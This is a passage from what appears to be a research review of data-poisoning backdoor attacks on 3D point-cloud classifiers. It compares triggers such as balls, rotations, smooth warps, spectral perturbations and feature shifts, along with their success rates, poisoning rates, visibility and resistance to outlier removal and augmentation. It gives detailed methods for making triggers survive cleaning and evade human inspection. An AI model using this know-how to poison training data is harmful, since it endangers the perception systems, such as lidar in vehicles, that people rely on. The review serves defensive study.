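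To test whether the carefully chosen position mattered, Xiang and colleagues repeated the attack that gets chairs classified as toilets, placing the regular sphere at 50 random positions, all at the same average distance from the chairs as the chosen one. The attack succeeded 94.0% of the time at the chosen position and 91.0% at the best random one, but some random positions did badly. Choosing the position carefully therefore mainly makes the attack more reliable, because an attacker who can't test the victim's model has no direct way to know whether a random position is a good one. The comparison covers only one pair of classes and one version of the cluster, so the benefit could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

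A further experiment shows that the poisoning is essential. Xiang and colleagues added 32 points to each test object, positioned so that the surrogate would misclassify that particular object, and tested the results on models trained on clean data. On PointNet++ and DGCNN, this succeeded at most 45% of the time, and it never worked for several pairs of classes. Points that fool one clean model often fail to fool another, whereas a backdoored model has been trained to respond to the cluster.

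Xiang and colleagues also examined which points a backdoored PointNet relied on, using one poisoned example from each of 36 attacks. In every example, some of the added points were critical points, which supply the largest value of some feature. We would expect this if the backdoor works through max pooling. Comparison with a clean PointNet would make the evidence stronger, because a cluster at the edge of an object might supply some of the largest values even without a backdoor.

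### How many poisoned clouds does it take?

Xiang and colleagues needed very few poisoned examples. For ModelNet40, they added 15 to the 8,843 clean clouds, or about 0.17% of the total. When they varied this number for three of the attacks, eight poisoned clouds (0.09%) were enough for a success rate above 80%. For KITTI, they added 30 to 1,800 clean clouds, or 1.6% of the total.

The cluster doesn't need many points either. The victim's system keeps a random 1,024 of the 2,048 points in each ModelNet40 object, so each added point has about a 50% chance of being kept. If the attacker adds five points, the chance that all of them are dropped is about 0.5⁵, or 3%. With 32 added points, about 16 are kept on average, and the chance of losing them all is negligible. In three attacks with between 5 and 40 added points, the success rate stayed above 80% and was only slightly lower with five points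 than with more.

This attack's poisoning rate of 0.17% is about a thirtieth of the 5% used in *PointBA*, but its backdoor is also narrower, so the rates alone don't show how much more efficient it is. A model that only has to classify chairs as toilets can rely partly on the chair's features, whereas Li and colleagues' trigger must override the features of 39 different classes. Xiang and colleagues' results don't show how the cluster would affect other objects, such as lamps.

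The poisoned examples also made up very different shares of the target class. ModelNet40 has about 340 toilets for training. Li and colleagues poisoned 5% of 9,843 objects, which added 492 objects falsely labelled "toilet", so about 59% of the class was poisoned. Xiang and colleagues added 15 to roughly 310 real toilets, so about 5% of the class was poisoned. Anyone who inspected the objects labelled "toilet" would find Li and colleagues' attack almost at once but might well miss Xiang and colleagues'.

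However, an attack on all classes can work with less than 5% of the data poisoned. Li and colleagues found that success with either trigger was only slightly lower when they poisoned 3% or less. Shan and colleagues later used a ball to attack all classes with 1% of the data poisoned for each target, about 98 clouds in ModelNet40, and success on PointNet was mostly above 99%. Even when four targets shared 0.3%, or seven or eight poisoned ModelNet40 clouds each, average success was above 50% in the hardest case. The gap between the two kinds of attack is therefore probably much smaller than the original papers suggest. Measuring it would require an experiment that used the same ball, position and network for both attacks and changed only the number of source classes.

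### What a person would see

The ball is an extra object, and people notice it. Gao and colleagues showed 20 participants a mix of altered and untouched objects and asked them to score, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that someone had modified each one. The ball scored 4.8 or 4.9, depending on the dataset, and the rotation scored between 1.7 and 2.8. The paper gives no score for the untouched objects, so it isn't clear whether participants were any more suspicious of the rotated ones.

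Gao and colleagues also measured the Chamfer distance, which was six to ten times as large for the ball as for the rotation, depending on the dataset. In this study, ranking the two triggers by this distance therefore gave the same order as the participants' ranking.

Li and colleagues suggest that the single point might be much harder to see than the ball, but they did not test this with people. In a street scene, even a visible cluster might not look suspicious, because someone inspecting the scan could mistake it for a carried object or stray points caused by vehicle exhaust. However, neither trigger hides the false labels, and a chair labelled "toilet" is still mislabelled when it is rotated.

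The rotation leaves an ordinary object in an ordinary pose. Li and colleagues give the example of a car tilted slightly upwards, which a backdoored model would classify as a plant. The tilt would not look like tampering, since cars tilt whenever they drive uphill. But the trigger could also occur by accident, as hats and scarves set off the bandana backdoor in face recognition. If the model classified every car on a slope as a plant, the system's owner would soon investigate. Neither Li and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues measured how often natural variation in pose would activate the backdoor.

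## Do point-cloud triggers survive routine cleaning and augmentation?

A trigger that smoothly warps the object survives cleaning and augmentation much better than the ball or rotation triggers do. Deleting stray points can remove the ball, and randomly rotating the training objects can hide the rotation. Many people who work with point clouds do both anyway, because scanners record stray points and varied training examples make a model more robust.

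### How outlier removal works

Statistical outlier removal deletes the points that lie unusually far from their neighbours. The backdoor studies mostly cite the version in *DUP-Net* by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018), which was meant to stop attackers from altering an object to fool a clean model. The filter first computes each point's average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x_j \in \mathrm{knn}(x_i,k)} \|x_i - x_j\|$$

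It then takes the mean $\bar d$ and the standard deviation σ of these averages over the whole cloud, and keeps only the points for which

$$d_i < \bar d + \alpha\sigma$$

A smaller α makes the filter stricter.

Whether the filter removes a trigger can depend on k, the number of nearest neighbours used to calculate each point's average distance. Suppose a ball of 10 points floats 0.3 away from a chair. With k = 2, both neighbours of a ball point are in the ball, at an average distance of 0.02. The average for a point on the chair is 0.03, so the filter keeps the ball. With k = 30, only nine of a ball point's neighbours are in the ball, at a distance of perhaps 0.05. The other 21 are on the chair, at least 0.3 away. The average is then at least (9 × 0.05 + 21 × 0.3) / 30 = 0.225, compared with about 0.1 for a point on the chair, so the filter would probably delete the whole ball.

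A rotation is safe from this filter because it leaves all the distances between points unchanged.

### Why the results for the ball conflict

In published results, the effect of cleaning and augmentation on triggers ranges from almost none to almost complete removal. The table gives success rates in percent. The clouds contain 1,024 points, but Xiang and colleagues started with 2,048, added the trigger and then kept a random 1,024. Their figures are for PointNet on the seven ModelNet40 class pairs.

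| Study | Trigger points | k | Points deleted | Filter applied | Success without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | About 30 | 2 | α = 1.1 | In training | 97.5 | 98.4 |
| Li and colleagues | About 30 | 20 | α = 1.1 | In training | 97.5 | 91.2 |
| Gao and colleagues | About 10 | 30 | 100 | In training | 100 | 17.2 |
| Shan and colleagues | About 10 | 15 | 8 | In training | 100 | 100 |
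| Shan and colleagues | About 10 | 15 | 10 | In training | 100 | 19.0 |
| Shan and colleagues, two balls | About 20 | 15 | 10 | In training | 100 | 100 |
| Feng and colleagues | About 31 | 60 | α = 0.5 | At test time | 98.9 | 46.5 |
| Xiang and colleagues, fixed radius | 32, about half kept | 2 | α = 1.1, both directions | At test time | 92–95 | 2–63 |
| Xiang and colleagues, density matched | Up to 32, about half kept | 2 | α = 1.1, both directions | At test time | 90–100 | 81–100 |

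The clearest evidence comes from Shan and colleagues, who varied only the number of points the filter deleted, keeping the ball and k fixed. When the filter deleted eight points, at least two of the ball's ten points remained, and the attack always worked. Deleting ten cut the success rate to 19%, but adding a second ball brought it back to 100%. The filter apparently has to remove nearly every trigger point, which fits the earlier finding that a single point can be enough for a backdoor.

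The size of the ball relative to the filter's settings probably explains most of the gap between Gao and colleagues' results and Li and colleagues'. Gao and colleagues' ball had 10 points, while their filter deleted 100 points and used a k of 30. Li and colleagues' ball had about 30 points and their k was never above 20, so a ball point's nearest neighbours could all be inside the ball. Li and colleagues give much the same reason for the filter's failure. Neither study tested the other's filter on its own ball, so this explanation is still an inference.

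Li and colleagues may also have used a much weaker filter than they intended. They describe α in their appendix as the percentage of points treated as outliers, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' formula it multiplies the standard deviation. If they deleted 1.1% of the points, or about 11, at least 19 of the ball's 30 points would survive whatever the value of k.

The filter's effect could also depend on whether it runs before training or only at test time. Removing the ball before training turns the poisoned examples into ordinary objects with false labels. This may be why clean accuracy in Gao and colleagues' experiment fell from 93.2% to 84.4% for the model poisoned with the ball, but by only one point for the model poisoned with the rotation, which the filter doesn't remove. Some of the remaining 17.2% success may then be ordinary errors caused by the false labels. If the filter runs only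 at test time, the model has already learned the trigger, and a few surviving points might activate it. None of these studies tested the same filter on the same ball at both stages, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Later papers tend to simplify these findings. Ning, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*, say that outlier removal easily eliminates ball triggers. *Information Blackhole* (2026) says only that preprocessing or augmentation can weaken the ball and rotation triggers, a claim closer to the evidence.

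### Matching the density of the object

Xiang and colleagues used the same filter settings as Li and colleagues (k = 2 and α = 1.1), yet their fixed-radius ball mostly failed. A likely reason is that their filter also deleted points unusually close to their neighbours, so it could remove a small, dense ball that would survive a filter for distant points alone. Zhou and colleagues' text describes the filter as removing both kinds of points, but their formula removes only the distant ones.

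The results for different objects fit this explanation. With the filter, the fixed-radius ball succeeded on 2% of sofas, 8% of night stands and 9% of vases, but on 49% of chairs, 51% of laptops and 63% of aeroplanes. Bulky objects have the same number of points spread further apart over a larger surface, so a ball with fixed spacing is more likely to look too dense beside them. Xiang and colleagues report that the filter deleted the whole ball in many objects, but they don't report whether the ball's points were too close together or too far apart.

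When the attacker adjusted the cluster's radius to match the object's density, the attack succeeded at least 81% of the time on PointNet and at least 80% on PointNet++ and DGCNN. On the KITTI street scans, even the fixed-radius ball worked at least 85% of the time. The points on a scanned object may be less evenly spaced, which would make σ larger and the filter more lenient, but this was not tested.

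The cluster also needs enough points. In three density-matched attacks, success stayed above 80% with the filter as long as the attacker added at least 15 points. With five points, it fell to roughly half. Random sampling keeps each point about half the time, so the chance that two or fewer of the five remain is (1 + 5 + 10) / 32, or 50%. Any point that remains then has fewer than two neighbours in the cluster, so the filter will usually delete it.

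Density matching may protect the trigger less against a filter with a larger k. With about 16 points left in the cluster after sampling, a filter with k = 30 would have to include neighbours on the object itself. Whether the cluster survives would then depend on how close it is to the object. Xiang and colleagues tested only k = 2.

Aggressive filtering also removes some of the few points that record distant pedestrians and cyclists, according to *Mirage* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that find objects in laser scans. It is unclear how filtering affects clean accuracy in Feng and colleagues' test. They report the same clean accuracy with and without the filter for each of the five attacks, which suggests that they did not filter the clean test objects.

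### Hiding a rotation among other rotations

Rotation augmentation turns each object by a new random angle every time it is used in training, but keeps its label. Suppose the trigger is a 10° rotation, the target class is "table" and the augmentation adds a random rotation of up to 20°. Clean chairs then appear at angles from 0° to 20°, labelled "chair". The poisoned chairs start at 10°, so they appear at angles from 10° to 30°, labelled "table". Between 10° and 20° both labels occur, but correctly labelled chairs are far more common, so a 10° turn no longer sets a poisoned chair apart.

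Gao and colleagues tested this with a 10° trigger and three ranges of random rotation:

| Random rotation in training | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| Up to 10° | 97.5 |
| Up to 20° | 11.7 |
| Up to 360° | 3.4 |

With the smallest range of random rotations, the angles of the clean and poisoned objects only just meet at 10°, so the model can still tell them apart. Gao and colleagues suggest that the trigger fails once the random rotations cover its angle.

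In Feng and colleagues' test of the smallest range, by contrast, random rotations of up to 10° cut the attack's success rate from 96.7% to 7.7%. The trigger's angle is right at the edge of the range in both tests, so a small difference in set-up might change the outcome. For example, Feng and colleagues may have rotated objects in both directions, which would make the clean and poisoned angles overlap. Either way, a defender would be safer with a range that extends well beyond any rotation an attacker is likely to use.

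The axis of rotation also matters. Li and colleagues rotated their training objects by up to 30° about an axis other than the trigger's, and attack success fell only from 95.2% to 89.8%. They state that rotating about the trigger's own axis stops the attack, but give no success rate. A defender doesn't know which axis the attacker chose and would have to vary all three. When Feng and colleagues varied all three by up to 10°, attack success was 30.5%.

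Augmentation hardly affects the ball trigger, which turns with the object. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the ball succeeded at least 98.7% of the time under each of six augmentations, including scaling, shifting and randomly deleting up to 20% of the points. The victim therefore needs both outlier removal and rotation to deal with the two simple triggers.

### A trigger that bends the object

Gao and colleagues designed their trigger, IRBA, to withstand both cleaning and augmentation. It adds no points, so it creates few outliers, and it bends the object in a way that ordinary rotation does not reproduce.

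The attacker first picks a few anchor points spread over the object, 16 in the main tests. For each anchor $a_j$, the method rotates and scales the whole object about that anchor:

$$T(x_i, a_j) = RS(x_i - a_j) + a_j$$

R is a rotation matrix and S a scaling matrix, and both are the same for every anchor and every poisoned object. This gives each point 16 possible new positions. The method then averages them, giving the nearest anchors the most weight:

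$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{\sum_j K_h(x_i,a_j)\,T(x_i,a_j)}{\sum_j K_h(x_i,a_j)}, \qquad K_h(x,a) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-a\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth h controls how quickly an anchor's influence fades with distance. Because R and S are the same everywhere, the result simplifies to

$$\hat{x}_i = RS(x_i - \bar a_i) + \bar a_i$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the weighted average of the anchors as seen from point $x_i$. Each point therefore turns and stretches about its own centre, and that centre shifts gradually across the object.

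A simple example has points on a line, anchors at 0 and 1, a scaling of 1.2, no rotation and h = 0.5. For the point at 0, the anchors have weights of 1 and 0.135, so its centre is at 0.119 and the point moves to −0.024. The point at 0.25 moves by 0.004, and the point at 0.5 stays where it is. Neighbouring points move by similar amounts, so the surface bends without tearing.

Gao and colleagues compared the three triggers on four networks and three datasets, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The combined defence was outlier removal and random rotation of up to 20° during training. The ranges cover all 12 combinations of network and dataset.

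| Trigger | Success without processing (%) | With outlier removal and rotation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 99–100 | 6–30 |
| Rotation | 91–98 | 4–15 |
| Smooth warping | 91–99 | 73–99 |

With both steps in place, warping succeeded about 90% of the time on average and fell below 80% only on PointCNN with ModelNet10. But it may need more poisoned data than the ball. When Ning and colleagues poisoned only 5% of the data and applied no special defence, warping succeeded 70% to 94% of the time on ModelNet40, depending on the network, while the ball always reached at least 98%. Ning and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, but Gao and colleagues also found that success rose with the poisoning rate up to about 8%.

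### Adding more steps

Gao and colleagues then added further processing steps one at a time, using PointNet++ on ModelNet10. Each row includes all the steps above it, and the figures are success rates in percent.

| Step added | Ball | Rotation | Smooth warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98.3 | 98.1 |
| Outlier removal | 17.2 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Rotation about one axis | 11.7 | 8.4 | 96.6 |
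| Rotation about three axes | 28.9 | 13.7 | 72.4 |
| Scaling | 7.0 | 6.5 | 63.1 |
| Shifting | 4.0 | 9.9 | 60.4 |
| Random deletion of points | 4.5 | 10.3 | 52.1 |
| Small random movements of points | 9.3 | 9.1 | 47.5 |

All seven steps together cut the warping trigger's success by about half. The largest single drop, 24 points, came with rotation by any angle about all three axes. Each later step removed 3 to 9 points, although these effects might differ if the order changed. Feng and colleagues tested augmentations one at a time, and none brought the warping trigger's success below 90%, but their rotations were limited to 10°.

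A 47.5% success rate is still dangerous if an attacker can try more than once. The processing also slightly reduced the clean accuracy of the model with the warping backdoor, from 93.2% to 90.7%.

Deleting points at random, without any other step, left the ball trigger's success rate at 100%, because random deletion rarely removes every trigger point. Zhou and colleagues' full defence, which removes outliers and then adds new points, cut that rate to 14.4% but left the rates for rotation and warping above 98%.

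Gao and colleagues also tested a defender who knows the warping method and augments with similar warps at random settings. The attack succeeded 55% to 91% of the time, depending on the range of settings. Knowing the general method helped less than knowing that an attacker might use a simple rotation, because the defender didn't know which of the many possible combinations of rotation, scaling and bandwidth the attacker had used.

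### What viewers noticed

The 20 viewers who scored the ball and rotation triggers for Gao and colleagues also scored the warped objects. Each entry below gives their average suspicion score, from 1 to 5, and then the Chamfer distance multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Ball | Rotation | Smooth warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet10 | 4.8 / 1.16 | 2.8 / 0.12 | 2.2 / 0.47 |
| ModelNet40 | 4.9 / 1.14 | 1.9 / 0.13 | 2.4 / 0.52 |
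| ShapeNetPart | 4.9 / 0.86 | 1.7 / 0.14 | 1.4 / 0.12 |

On ModelNet10, warping changed the objects about four times as much as rotation by Chamfer distance, but viewers found it less suspicious. On the other two datasets, the triggers ranked in the same order on both measures. The difference of 0.6 in viewer scores on ModelNet10 could be due to chance, since there were only 20 viewers and the paper does not report how much their scores varied.

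How the objects are shown probably matters too. Viewers in Feng and colleagues' study had a clean copy for comparison. Both triggers scored much higher there, and warping looked more suspicious than rotation. Viewers may overlook a bent chair until they can compare it with the original. A person checking a public dataset usually has no clean copy, so Gao and colleagues' study is more realistic for that purpose.

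The Chamfer distances also differ between the two papers. On ModelNet40, Feng and colleagues' values for rotation and warping are about four times as large as Gao and colleagues', as we would expect if Feng and colleagues scaled their objects to twice the size, because the formula squares the distances. Their value for the ball is only about a third as large, perhaps because they placed it closer to the object. The ball therefore has the largest Chamfer distance of the three triggers in Gao and colleagues' paper and the smallest in Feng and colleagues'.

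## How far have later point-cloud triggers reduced the visible change, and at what cost?

Two later triggers, IBAPC and SPBA, change an object's shape much less on average than the ball, the rotation or smooth warping, and still succeed more than 90% of the time. However, both were designed for an attacker who controls the victim's whole training process, whereas the earlier attackers only contributed training data. Among the newer triggers for attackers who only contribute data, iBA changes the shape less than the ball or warping but generally more than the rotation, and SRBA leaves the shape untouched but alters other measurements stored with each point.

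### Errors from rebuilding an object

*iBA* (Bian, Tian and Liu, 2024) uses an autoencoder's errors as the trigger. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds an imperfect copy from that code. The one in *iBA* compresses 1,024 points into 512 numbers, then folds a flat grid of 32 by 32 points into the shape that the numbers describe. The folded grid can't follow every detail of an object, so the copy has faint grid-like textures and distortions. These differ from object to object but have enough in common for a classifier to learn them. The attacker replaces some training objects with their copies, labels the copies as the target class and publishes the dataset.

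With 2% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 98.8% of the time on PointNet++, DGCNN, PointCNN and the transformer-based PCT. On PointNet, it succeeded 81% of the time on ModelNet10, 82% on ModelNet40 and 95% on ShapeNetPart. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points. Bian and colleagues suggest that the other networks are more sensitive to the trigger because they rely more on fine geometric detail. Ning and colleagues tested MirrorAttack, an earlier version of iBA, with 5% of the data poisoned and also found that it succeeded less often on PointNet. On the two ModelNet datasets, it succeeded 65% and 69% of the time on PointNet, but at least 93% of the time on five other networks.

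Bian and colleagues measured the visible change by Chamfer distance and also by Hausdorff distance, which takes the largest distance from any point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud instead of the average. Their figures for ModelNet40 are:

| Trigger | Chamfer distance (× 100) | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Rotation by 10° | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Smooth warping | 0.47 | 0.14 |
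| iBA | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The ball and smooth warping have similar Chamfer distances, but the ball's Hausdorff distance is more than three times that of warping because its points lie well away from the object. The Hausdorff distance therefore better matches the judgments of viewers, who find the ball the most suspicious. iBA's Chamfer distance is less than half that of warping, but iBA still changes the object more than a 10° rotation does.

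An attacker who wants a weaker trigger can't average the original and the copy directly, because their points don't correspond. Bian and colleagues describe both shapes as functions on a sphere and blend the functions, which lets the attacker choose any strength in between.

iBA's main advantage over the rotation is that simple augmentation doesn't undo it. On DGCNN, success stayed at 98.9% or higher under outlier removal and each of six augmentations, applied one at a time. Several steps together did far more damage. When Ning and colleagues attacked PointNet with KITTI scans, outlier removal and rotation about all three axes cut success from 86% to 11%, and four more steps cut it to 4%.

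### Sliding points along the surface

Another way to preserve a shape is to slide its points along the surface. Moving a point on a flat tabletop 0.02 upwards makes a bump, but moving it 0.02 sideways leaves the tabletop flat. Even on a sphere of radius 0.5, moving a point 0.02 along a tangent leaves it only 0.0004 outside the surface. Sliding points this way still adds to the Chamfer distance, although a viewer would see little difference in the shape.

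Gao, Xia and Pan (2025), in *Affinity Backdoor Attacks in Point Clouds*, combined slides of this kind with a choice of classes meant to help the trigger survive corrupted data, such as noisy scans. They argue that poisoned objects lie closer than clean ones to the boundary between two classes, so corruption tends to push them back into their original class. Their attack therefore uses classes with an "affinity", for which the shift caused by corruption helps the attacker. They report a high success rate and better resistance to corruption than earlier attacks.

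This choice makes the attack less flexible. Shan and colleagues point out that it depends on affinities between particular classes, so the attacker can't apply the trigger to every object, as they can with a ball trigger.

### Describing a shape by its frequencies

Fan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifier in Graph Spectral Domain*, introduced a method called IBAPC, which adds the trigger to a description of the object in terms of frequencies. The first step is to link each point to its nearest neighbours, which forms a graph. In a low-frequency pattern, linked points move together, and in a high-frequency pattern they move in different directions. The graph Fourier transform measures how much of each pattern a shape S contains:

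$$L = D - A = U\Lambda U^\top, \qquad \hat S = U^\top S$$

The matrix A records which points are linked, and D records how many links each point has. The columns of U are the patterns, and Λ holds their frequencies.

The transform describes two linked points using two patterns, called frequencies. In the first, both points move up together. In the second, one moves up and the other down. For points at heights 1 and 3, the transform gives 2.83 for the first pattern and −1.41 for the second. Adding 0.1 to the first number and transforming back raises both points by 0.07. Adding 0.1 to the second instead raises one point by 0.07 and lowers the other by the same amount. With 1,024 points, a change to one frequency spreads over many of them, so no single point has to stand out.

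IBAPC alternates between updating the function that adds the trigger and updating the victim's model, so the attacker must control the training process. Ning and colleagues criticise this as less practical than supplying training data.

### Hiding the trigger on uneven surfaces

Feng and colleagues apply the same transform to small patches of an object instead of the whole. Their method, SPBA, picks 32 well-spread points and forms a patch from the 32 points nearest to each. It then looks for patches where a small change should be hard to notice, starting from the curvature at each point x:

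$$C(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q \in N(x)} \left| \left\langle \frac{q-x}{\|q-x\|},\, n_x \right\rangle \right|$$

N(x) contains the k = 10 nearest neighbours of x, and n_x is the normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface at x. In the middle of a flat tabletop, the direction from x to every neighbour is at right angles to the normal, so C is 0. If three of the ten neighbours lie over the edge, at 45° below the tabletop, each contributes 0.71 and the average over all ten gives a C of 0.21.

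A point's score is the standard deviation of C among its neighbours, and a patch's score is the average over its points. A smooth sphere is curved everywhere but would score close to zero because its curvature hardly varies. The flowers in a vase would score much higher than the vase. Feng and colleagues argue that people have no fixed idea of how such a complex region should look, so they are less likely to notice a change there.

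SPBA adds one trigger, ξ, to the frequencies of the 16 highest-scoring patches:

$$S^p = U\big(U^\top S + \xi\big) = S + U\xi$$

The second step holds because U multiplied by its transpose is the identity matrix. Although ξ is the same for every patch, U depends on how the patch's points are linked, so each patch changes differently. The total size of the change is the same for every patch because U preserves lengths. Where patches overlap, the method keeps only the first change to each point. On average, it moves 452 of the 1,024 points.

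Feng and colleagues optimise the trigger and the model in turn. They first hold the trigger fixed and update the model on clean and poisoned objects. Then they hold the model fixed and adjust the trigger to reduce

$$\sum_{X} \Big[\, \ell\big(f_\theta(T(X)), y_t\big) + \lambda_1 d_E + \lambda_2 d_C + \lambda_3 d_H \Big]$$

where T adds the trigger to an object X. The first term is small when the model gives the target class a high probability. The other three penalise the Euclidean, Chamfer and Hausdorff distances between the original object and the altered one.

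Raising λ₁ forces the trigger to be smaller, which shows directly how much success the attacker gives up. These results are for PointNet++ on ModelNet40:

| λ₁ | Success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Chamfer distance (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.4 | 89.7 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 98.5 | 89.5 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 98.0 | 89.4 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 92.7 | 87.6 | 0.08 |

Reducing the distance from 0.72 to 0.11 lowered the success rate by only 1.4 points. The next reduction, to 0.08, lowered the success rate by five points and clean accuracy by nearly two. There seems to be a limit below which this design can't shrink the trigger without larger losses in performance.

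### How SPBA compares with earlier triggers

Feng and colleagues compared five triggers on four networks, with 10% of the data poisoned. The table shows the averages. Each entry gives attack success and clean accuracy in percent, then the Chamfer distance multiplied by 1,000.

| Trigger | ModelNet40 | ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – / 89.7 / – | – / 98.8 / – |
| Ball (PointBA) | 98.4 / 89.8 / 4.08 | 99.7 / 98.6 / 7.48 |
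| Rotation (PointBA) | 95.7 / 89.1 / 5.31 | 98.1 / 98.4 / 5.67 |
| Smooth warping (IRBA) | 94.1 / 89.2 / 18.54 | 97.4 / 98.0 / 16.06 |
| IBAPC | 94.8 / 88.7 / 1.52 | 96.5 / 97.8 / 0.80 |
| SPBA | 97.6 / 89.2 / 1.08 | 98.6 / 98.4 / 0.51 |

SPBA has the smallest Chamfer distance on both datasets, and its success rate is about one percentage point below the ball trigger's. When Feng and colleagues applied outlier removal and six augmentations one at a time, its success rate was at least 95% in each test. With 2.5% of the data poisoned, it succeeded 96% of the time on PointNet++.

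The averages combine very different results for different networks. On ModelNet40, SPBA's distance was 0.11 for PointNet++ but 2.60 for PointNet. Feng and colleagues lowered λ₁ to a tenth of its usual value for PointNet to make training more stable. iBA also did worst on PointNet, so the network itself may be harder to attack with subtle changes to the surface.

The viewers in this study, who had a clean copy for comparison, gave SPBA an average suspicion score of 1.5 out of 5 and IBAPC 2.8, both lower than the 3.3 for rotation. This is the best evidence that the newer triggers are harder to see. However, the size of SPBA's trigger depends on the victim's network, and the study doesn't specify which network's trigger the viewers saw. The PointNet version might have seemed more suspicious.

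Choosing patches by curvature made only a modest difference. On ModelNet40, it gave an average success rate of 97.6% and a Chamfer distance of 1.08, compared with 96.4% and 1.29 for randomly chosen patches. Most of the improvement over older triggers must therefore come from the rest of the design. Uneven regions were chosen to hide the trigger from people, but the viewers did not compare the two versions, so it is still unclear whether they do.

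Working with patches reduces the trigger to 32 rows of numbers, from 1,024 in IBAPC, and cuts the computation needed to add it to an object by about 98%.

### Changing the input but not the shape

Many point clouds include features besides coordinates. A laser scanner records how strongly each point reflected its light, and a CAD model can supply the surface normal at each point. Ning and colleagues put their trigger, SRBA, entirely in these extra features. They choose a subset of points spread over the object and add the same shift to each point's extra features.

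For example, an attack might change a point's reflected intensity from 0.2 to 0.5 but leave its position at (1, 2, 0.5). Since no coordinate changes, the Chamfer distance between the original and altered shapes is zero. A picture of the object also looks the same, unless the software colours the points by intensity.

The trigger works only on models that use point features in addition to coordinates. Ning and colleagues note that many classifiers and object detectors do. In their experiments, six networks used normals on the ModelNet datasets and intensity on KITTI.

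The attacker contributes training data and uses a surrogate model to search for a suitable shift. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate was between 94.4% and 100% across all 18 combinations of network and dataset, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. In tests on PointNet, most of 50 randomly chosen shifts also worked, so the search is helpful but usually unnecessary. Shifting only 100 points gave a success rate of about 80%.

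Success rates were much lower, between 39% and 91%, when the attacker wanted a different wrong answer for each class of object. This is harder because the model has to recognise both the trigger and the original object.

The change to the input can be large even when the shape is identical. Ning and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the points of one cloud have to move, on average, to turn it into the other. Because SRBA leaves the shape unchanged, its distance must come entirely from the extra features. On ModelNet10, the distance was 2.92 for SRBA, 1.37 for smooth warping and 0.94 for the ball. With a smaller shift, SRBA's distance fell to 0.73 and the attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time.

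Someone inspecting the extra features might therefore notice SRBA more easily than someone looking at the shape. A defender could also recompute the normals from the coordinates, which should erase the trigger. Intensity can't be recomputed this way, because the coordinates don't determine it.

Routine cleaning and augmentation had almost no effect on SRBA because they alter only the points' coordinates, not their reflectance. With seven of these steps combined, SRBA still succeeded 99.6% of the time on KITTI, compared with 22% for smooth warping and 4% for iBA. These results don't show whether an attacker could make a real object reflect light in the required way.

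### Did the attacker need more control?

The Chamfer distances for iBA and SPBA come from different papers, so they aren't directly comparable. But both papers also measured a 10° rotation and smooth warping, and in both the distance for warping was about 3.5 times that for rotation. The rotation distance can therefore serve as a rough common unit. The table uses this unit for results on ModelNet40 and gives success rates as a range over the networks tested.

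| Trigger | What the attacker controls | Poisoning rate | Chamfer distance (rotation = 1) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth warping | Some training data | 10% | 3.5 | 92–98 |
| iBA | Some training data | 2% | 1.5 | 82–99.8 |
| SRBA | Some training data | 5% | 0 | 94–99 |
| IBAPC | The whole training process | 10% | 0.3 | 92–97 |
| SPBA | The whole training process | 10% | 0.2 | 97–98 |

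Attacks that changed the shape less did not generally have lower success rates. Those with the smallest changes did assume greater control over training, except for SRBA, which needs a victim whose model reads extra features. iBA changes the shape seven or eight times as much as SPBA does. Feng and colleagues describe their assumption of full control as consistent with earlier attacks. IBAPC did assume full control, but the ball, rotation and warping attacks needed only some of the training data.

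More control over training plausibly helps because the model can learn to respond to a change that ordinary training might miss. But the comparison doesn't prove that SPBA needs this control, since the designs differ in other ways. In their experiments, Feng and colleagues always optimised the trigger together with the victim's model. A better test would be to optimise the trigger on a surrogate model, then give the poisoned objects to a victim who trains independently. If the attack still worked, someone who only supplied data could use a trigger that is both very faint and reliable.

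### Why STONE returned to the ball

In STONE, published in November 2025, Shan and colleagues accepted a more visible trigger, a ball, so that its position could select one of several target classes at test time. They kept the radius fixed because a larger ball would be easier to see.

They also offer a theory of why balls in different places don't interfere. It treats the network as a method that classifies an object by its similarity to the training examples. For a ball at a distance d from its position in training, the probability of the target class is then roughly

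$$g(d) = \frac{A + B\,e^{-cd^2}}{C + B\,e^{-cd^2}}$$

A is the object's similarity to clean examples of the target class, C is its similarity to all clean examples, and B is its similarity to the poisoned examples when d = 0. The constant c controls how quickly the similarity to the poisoned examples fades as the ball moves. If A is 1, B is 90 and C is 10, the probability falls from 0.91 at the original position to 0.17 when the exponential reaches 0.01. The theory explains why success falls as the ball moves, but the attacker still needs experiments to find how far apart the balls must be.

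Using two balls per target instead of one made the attack more reliable. With 1% of the data poisoned, split among four targets, average success was 94.4% to 99.1% with one ball and 99.3% to 100% with two. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the second ball makes the trigger easier to see.

Their view of the single ball is harder to accept. When comparing existing triggers, they rated the ball as stealthy and smooth warping as not stealthy, but people in both viewer studies found the ball more suspicious than warping. The gap was much smaller when viewers had a clean copy for comparison.

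Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Shan and colleagues asked whether a trigger stays hidden when the attacker varies its settings, and they argue that warping often doesn't. But a conspicuous ball is still conspicuous when it is moved to another corner. Shan and colleagues also point out that the ball fills only about 0.05% of the space around the object, but that percentage is a poor guide to what people notice.

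STONE has an advantage over the fainter triggers because it can handle several targets even if the attacker only contributes training data. IBAPC can also handle several targets, but its attacker has to control the training process.

### Backdoors that replace the whole shape

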